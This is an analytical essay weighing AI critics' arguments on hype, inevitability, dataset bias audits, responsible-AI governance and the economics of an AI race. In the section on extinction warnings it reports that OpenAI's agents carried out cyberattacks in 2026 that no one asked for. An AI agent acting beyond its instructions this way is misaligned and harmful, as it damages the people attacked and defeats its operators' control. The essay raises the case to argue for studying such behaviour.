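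This contradicts several of Bender and Hanna's claims. Their book treats the promise that AI will soon do science as hype, but AI now does it in mathematics. Bender cites as an early warning against hype Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", but AI systems have started to do this. Bender also wrote that the things sold as AI are all separate, purpose-built systems. That is still true of face matching and protein prediction, but a single language model now translates, programs and does mathematics. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed AI agents, which Bender described as text machines connected to other software so that they take "random actions" in the world. But agents can now complete a day's programming, which they could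 not do by acting at random.

The case against inevitability doesn't depend on any of these claims. Companies profit from seeming unstoppable whether or not their products work, and a disproof of the Hirsch conjecture doesn't settle whether a clinic should record its patients. The questions of who benefits, who is harmed and what they can do about it apply equally to a system that works.

However, Bender and Hanna lose an easy argument for refusing AI as the systems improve. People lose nothing by refusing a product that doesn't work, but refusing one that works means giving something up, perhaps to a competitor who accepts it. The pressures to race and to adopt therefore grow, and a critic has to show that refusal is worth the loss. Bender and Hanna also complain that "AI is inevitable" has no clear subject, and this complaint has lost some of its force. It works well against a vague instruction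 to "embrace AI", but Amodei's race argument is about the most capable general models, and everyone involved knows which ones those are.

### Two objections from people who share their worries

Kagan-Kans thinks that dismissing AI does political damage, because people who believe it is fake and expect the bubble to burst by itself see no need to regulate it or prepare for it. Transformer cites the magazine n+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before three much stronger models came out. He compares "it only predicts the next word" to the old line that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Both facts sound deflating, but you can't judge the size of the effects from either. He also argues that the left has almost nothing to say about how governments could use AI to provide better services, or whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence.

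This criticism is partly unfair to Bender and Hanna, who accept uses such as spell-checkers and tools that help radiologists, and who ask for a lot of regulation. It better fits many of the people who repeat the parrot line secondhand.

Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls showing more Americans worried about AI than enthusiastic, local campaigns against data centres, majority support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California, and wide public sympathy for the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023. The data centre votes that November were further evidence for his view. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found his reply persuasive but mostly sided with the critics.

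Merchant has shown that opponents of AI can win without settling what the models can do. A resident can vote on a data centre without judging the octopus argument about whether language models understand meaning. But a legislator writing rules for AI agents needs to know whether they act at random or can carry out a long plan, because the two call for different rules. Kagan-Kans is right that the sceptics give bad advice on that question.

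Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object from the left in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, arguing that if all the hype vanished tomorrow, hardly any of the problems would go with it. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech it dislikes. The system will flag the wrong people, and calling it overhyped amounts to complaining that it does its job badly. But those errors help a government that wants foreigners to keep quiet, because everyone then fears being next.

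They make a similar argument about wages. Kagan-Kans was baffled that critics think employers will replace workers with something that can't do the work. Blix and Glimmer reply that an employer only needs to threaten to replace workers to hold their pay down, and that buyers often accept worse goods if they are cheap enough, as they do with flat-pack furniture. Translators have already experienced this. Bender describes how they lost work after ChatGPT appeared and were instead offered jobs correcting machine translations, at lower rates even though the work was not correspondingly easier.

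So Bender knows about the problem, and Blix and Glimmer concede that most people who talk about hype do. They disagree about emphasis, which matters more now because each new model weakens the argument that AI works badly and strengthens the argument about who holds power over wages.

### Boosters, doomers and the calls to slow down

Bender and Hanna reject warnings of extinction for much the same reason they reject promises of paradise. Both make AI look powerful and its makers important. Their book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers a fantasy that distracts from people like Williams and the schoolgirls whose classmates use apps to "undress" their photographs.

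Estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction are unreliable because there is no record of past extinctions by AI to base them on. That makes 0 as hard to defend as 90%. The evidence that extinction risk distracts from other issues is also weaker than it sounds. In the podcast episode, Bender noted that one of Schumer's nine forums dealt entirely with this subject, which left eight for everything else.

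Their better argument is about blame. The episode was about a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, observed that nobody discussing nuclear weapons treats the bombs as the decision-makers. Hanna asked why the panel focused on autonomous systems and not on the people who connect them to critical infrastructure. That is a fair question to ask OpenAI about the cyberattacks its agents carried out in 2026. OpenAI built and ran those agents, so it is responsible. But nobody there asked for the attacks, and preventing more of them requires studying what agents do without being told to, as many of the people Bender and Hanna call doomers do.

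Bender's objection to an AI treaty is weaker. She said that nuclear treaties bind governments over their own weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have governments make promises about private companies. Governments regularly make such promises. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies.

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, and Amodei himself called for a slower pace in September.

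Bender and Hanna remained as critical as before. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, included a complaint that leading Democrats were getting closer to "'AI safety' grifters". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender worried that the new money would help steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers and away from present ones (KIRO 7). Neither remark addresses what the employees had asked for.

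The calls could be marketing. A company about to sell shares gains if investors think its product could change the world, even for the worse. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argued that the story left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Endorsing a letter that asked only for tools also required little of the companies. Many people have asked why they keep building if they believe the warnings. The companies answer with the race argument, which is consistent but also convenient for them.

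Marketing explains employees' warnings much less well. Merchant's *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of their systems killing everyone by the end of the decade. He also accused the companies of not acting responsibly. Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but resigning and calling the company reckless would be an odd way to advertise it. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips and has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, instead argued against slowing down and said to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)).

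The companies' leaders probably have mixed motives, and one way to find out more is to see whether they accept limits that cost them money. But their motives don't show whether the danger is real. Whatever those motives are, over a thousand people who build AI conceded in the July letter that people could choose how fast it develops, and Bender and Hanna could have quoted them against anyone who calls AI inevitable.

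## Birhane and Dignum on evidence, governance and the AI race, from 2022 to 2026

Before employees signed July's letter on how fast AI should develop, Birhane had examined what AI researchers count as progress. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's main argument sentence by sentence and noted every quality that its writers presented as a merit. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96 papers, and usually meant beating earlier systems on a standard test. Only 15 papers made a real attempt to explain how the work would meet a social need, and 68 mentioned no such need. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of them discussed it.

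Some of these omissions are innocent, since conference papers are short and a proof about an optimisation method may have no obvious victims. The way the papers defined performance is more revealing, because researchers averaged over all cases and counted each case equally. Suppose someone tests two face-matching programs on 900 light-skinned people and 100 dark-skinned people. The first is right for 99% of the light-skinned people and 60% of the dark-skinned people, which averages 95.1%. The second is right for 94% of each group. The first program scores higher on the usual measure, but a researcher who ranked programs by their worst result for any group would pick the second.

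Of the 84 papers that praised efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. More often, efficiency meant that researchers could run a bigger model or use more data on the same equipment. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years.

People chose scale and average accuracy as goals, and Birhane and her colleagues say that the field "could be otherwise". That is well supported for the field as a whole, but less true of a young researcher working alone, because some reviewers treat a record score as a requirement, and a paper that pursues a different goal may never be published. Conferences can change these expectations for everyone at once. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences that Birhane's team studied, later required authors to write about the broader impact of their work, though adding a paragraph on impact is much easier than giving up a goal.

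### What happened when the data grew

Birhane then tested one of these goals, scale, by checking whether a larger dataset contains more hate speech. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned web pictures, one with 400 million pairs and the other with about 2 billion. Developers use such collections to train image generators. The team sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through a program that scores text for hate speech. It flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger, a rise of about 15%. The team's headline figure of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller collection with the lowest plausible rate for the larger.

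The program measures hate only roughly. It gave a hate score of 0.9 out of 1 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which is hostile but ordinary political writing. A bigger problem is that the two collections differ in more than size. LAION, the group that made them, kept a picture only if another AI model gave its match with the caption a high enough score. LAION lowered the minimum score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection, so the audit can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the looser test.

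This weakens the claim that scale itself increases hateful content, but it supports Birhane's argument that people choose what to build. LAION had already considered 0.28 for the first collection and chose the "conservative value of 0.3", but somebody then changed that decision. Birhane suspects that LAION wanted to pass a target of 5 billion pictures, though she has no direct evidence of the motive.

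In a later audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested models trained on the two collections. The models had to choose one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person", for each of 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. The largest type of model labelled 12% of Black men "criminal" when trained on the smaller collection and 77% when trained on the larger one. But its use of "suspicious person" fell by about as much as its use of "criminal" rose, so it had mostly replaced one derogatory label with another. In the smaller types of model, more data made the "criminal" label less common, from 89% to 49% of Black men in one case. The team warns that rewording the labels could reverse the results.

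These models are old, and their results don't show what a 2026 system would do with the same portraits. Newer evidence does support the link between data and behaviour. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million images of people in the smaller collection. How often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on it. If so much of the bias comes from the data, the people who choose the data have a lot of control over the bias.

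### Birhane's demand for evidence

In an interview with eolas Magazine, *Ensuring responsible and ethical design for AI*, Birhane said "there is nothing inevitable about AI" because people make these systems and can shape how others build, use and govern them. She also cited language models' struggles with school mathematics. That is no longer a good reason to doubt them, but most of what she asks for doesn't depend on that example.

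She set out her demands more fully in an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. She criticized "AI for good", a label that companies and international bodies attach to projects against hunger, violence or poor schooling, and compared these projects to building a palace with rotting wood. She argued that the problems need political will and negotiation, that the tools carry the prejudices of their data, and that some of the companies involved also supply armies and damage the environment. She thinks the label helps companies answer the growing movement to refuse AI by giving them something nice to point to.

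Birhane overstates this when she says that no technology can solve such problems. Governments ended smallpox by organising vaccination, but they also needed a vaccine. She is more practical when she argues that governments are buying AI based on promises. Critics usually try to document harm, but sellers can respond that the benefits will be larger. Birhane wants governments to make sellers prove those benefits.

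If a company offered an education ministry an AI tutor for 10,000 schools, Birhane's rule would require the company to show first that pupils who used it learned more than similar pupils who didn't, perhaps in 100 schools over a year. The ministry could then ask whether spending the same money on teachers would have done more. A good trial might well favour the tutor, a result that Birhane's position leaves open but McQuillan's mostly rules out. Birhane would then have to accept the result or explain which other harms outweigh it. She expects slow damage that a trial might miss, such as AI making the rich more powerful, but she calls this a suspicion, and it needs evidence too.

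Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, doubts that better information will be enough. He argues that hype matters because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, whether or not its claims are accurate, and that the remedy is to contest that power. A minister who wants to look modern may buy the tutor even if it does badly in a trial. But Birhane's demand could do more than inform ministers if it became law, because parents and teachers could then sue a minister who bought the tutor without a trial.

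Birhane also wants to drop the label "AI for good" and direct money to small organisations that build technology for their own communities. She says these organisations rarely use the label and get little credit for their work. Her proposal resembles McQuillan's decomputing, but she addresses it to governments, and she has served on the United Nations' AI advisory body and now sits on Ireland's advisory council. Small projects would need to pass the same test as large ones, because good intentions don't show that a tool works.

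### Dignum's weather and umbrellas

Dignum thinks policymakers now treat AI like the weather. In her July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that people can look at a forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella, but they can't change the weather. In her view, policymakers prepare for AI's consequences, for instance with retraining schemes, but never ask whether anyone should build the systems that make retraining necessary. She sees the belief in inevitability as part of what AI companies have made, because people who hold it don't try to change anything.

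It can also redirect money. As Dignum remembers it, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once said that the climate problem was too big to solve, so the only option was to invest massively in AI to solve it. Money spent that way isn't available for power lines or insulation. Dignum also calls AI investment a pyramid scheme that can never pay everyone back. Her argument doesn't need this forecast about profits, because even a profitable investment uses money that could have gone elsewhere.

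In *The AI Paradox*, Dignum applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several AI companies aim to build. If AGI means a system more intelligent than any one person, she argues, we already have it, because two people working together are more intelligent than either alone, and a society that cooperates well is more capable still. So she would rather use AI to help people coordinate than try to build a machine that does everything without them.

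This is a good argument against that definition of AGI, but the companies want a capable worker that they can copy thousands of times and run day and night, which a society can't supply. Mathematicians had cooperated on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for years before an OpenAI system disproved it. Dignum could reply that this is the sort of help she has in mind, if mathematicians decide what to do with it. She has shown that people have another goal available, and that they should have to argue for AGI instead of treating it as the natural next step.

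Dignum wants people to ask when AI is appropriate before they ask whether a system is accurate or fair, and "never, for this" is a possible answer. In the invented example of the town council that scored people for hardship grants, an auditor might spend months checking whether the score treats renters fairly. Dignum would first ask why the council wants a score. If it only needs to catch people who hide income, it could write that as a rule and have a simple program apply it. Ben, who lost his grant because he moved house, would then have a rule he could challenge.

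That also illustrates her point that engineers know other ways to build AI. For decisions about grants, a system of explicit rules may be the better choice and is available today. This example is a weaker reply to the claim that a rival will build the most capable model, because nobody has built a rule-based system that can program or translate as well as a language model.

### Whether "responsible" AI gives too much away

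Bender thinks that talk of responsible AI use is a trap. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, a newsletter of 28 August 2026 by Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney, describes an "untenable middle ground" held by people who admit that AI does harm but want to keep some uses. Bender and Muldowney think that anyone who takes this position ends up defending OpenAI, Google and the rest as "not all bad". One argument they keep meeting is that AI is risky for most people but the speaker knows how to use it carefully. They reply by asking how the speaker could know. Another points to people with real unmet needs, such as those who can't get health advice. They answer that a real need doesn't show that a chatbot meets it, or that using one is worth the harm.

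Hanna shares the suspicion. The July 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?*, presented "responsible use" and "harm reduction" in schools as a new kind of boosterism. The danger is real, because a school that writes a policy on the responsible use of chatbots has usually already decided to have them, perhaps without a vote. McQuillan makes the same complaint about AI governance in general.

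The newsletter does not target Dignum by name, and much of its argument does not apply to her because it is mostly about individuals who promise to be careful. Dignum is talking about institutions, and she begins with the option of not building. She also sees the danger of lending companies respectability. When the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, its 2026 document on AI, she objected that Anthropic had been involved while people who label data for AI companies and people harmed by AI had very little say. She also thought the document responded to AI as if it were inevitable.

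Dignum has a good case for governing AI as well as refusing it. Some systems are already running, and a patient with a misleading NarxCare score needs a right of appeal now. Refusal also has to be enforced if it is to last. If a town rejects face recognition but the county police use it there anyway, residents need a law and a court, which are both forms of governance. Bender and Hanna accept this when they ask for bans. Some users are also good judges of their own needs. A blind person who uses a chatbot to read menus, for example, can check its description against the dish that arrives.

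Dignum adds that treating AI as the property of a few big companies is a mistake, since universities and nonprofits build it too. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) similarly argues that protesters who attack "AI" as if it were one thing unintentionally reinforce the companies' hype. Bender and Muldowney would agree with part of this. They advise people to distinguish between the technologies sold as AI, and they are happy for researchers to use software that turns scanned pages into text. They also suggest asking what need a tool would meet, how else one could meet it, and what evidence there is that the tool works. These questions fit Dignum's position too, and Birhane, who calls her own position "responsible AI", asks every seller for evidence that its tool works.

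The remaining disagreement is over whether institutions that ask these questions will ever say no to a powerful company. Their past decisions can partly settle this. Bender's description of a ministry's ethics board is probably right if the board has reviewed 40 systems and approved them all. But a board that has stopped ten of them, with the ministry complying, has refused more AI than most boycotts do.

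### The race objection

A government might accept all of this and still say that it can't hold back while a rival builds AI. Cecile (2026), who shares the fears of AI's opponents, makes a version of this argument to them in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*. Cecile argues that people can't uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it, so they must adapt to it even if they don't adopt it.

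This example illustrates the objection's assumptions with two developers who each decide whether to build a very powerful system. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, and the other's payoffs work the same way.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So each developer builds, regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each gets 1, although both would have preferred that they both hold back and get 3 each.

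If building carries an expected penalty of 2, such as a fine of 4 with an even chance of getting caught, a lone builder gets 2, less than the 3 for holding back. If both build, each gets −1, less than the 0 for holding back alone. Holding back is then best whatever the other side does. With these numbers, any expected penalty above 1 is enough, so a fine of 4 works if inspectors catch more than one builder in four. When Amodei said in January that nobody could enforce a ban, he was in effect saying that the chance of catching a builder was too low. Better inspection could change that without anyone having to uninvent anything.

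The race also changes if there is no penalty but building alone is worth only 2. Each developer should then do what it expects its rival to do, since holding back is worth more if the rival holds back (3 rather than 2) and building is worth more if the rival builds (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint is stable once it exists, but it needs trust, because with these payoffs each developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

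If building alone is really worth 2 but sales hype convinces both developers that it is worth 4, they will race. Correcting that belief could make restraint possible without inspectors. But if building alone really is worth 4, correcting hype won't help, and restraint will require a penalty or some other change in the payoffs. Real races involve more than two developers, who can watch one another and adjust their speed over many years, which may make cooperation easier or harder than in the table.

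The five scholars mostly dispute the value of the prize. Dignum calls the race to be first "another type of inevitability" that people have learned, and says that everyone is rushing towards a point nobody can describe, probably a cliff. If both developers came to believe this, the payoff of 4 would shrink. She also wants international organisations to deal with the most urgent questions. They are the obvious bodies to set a penalty, but she admits that they are falling behind the race and doesn't explain how they would carry out inspections. Birhane doesn't discuss the race in either interview. Her demand for evidence could correct an exaggerated view of the prize, though a government that fears a rival's weapons is unlikely to wait for the results of a trial.

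McQuillan's argument against "sovereign" AI may give a country's citizens a good reason to want to leave the AI race. But it doesn't change a foreign developer's incentives, and a people's council in one country can't fine a company in another.

Bender and Hanna's argument depends most heavily on the prize for winning the AI race being small, because Bender dismisses the idea of an AI treaty, the most likely source of a penalty for racing. The results of 2026 have made it much harder to argue that the prize is small. Bender and Hanna could partly make up for this by borrowing an argument from the people they call doomers. By Grace's reasoning, a developer who fears ruin has little reason to race, so a believable warning of catastrophe can reduce the prize even when the technology works.
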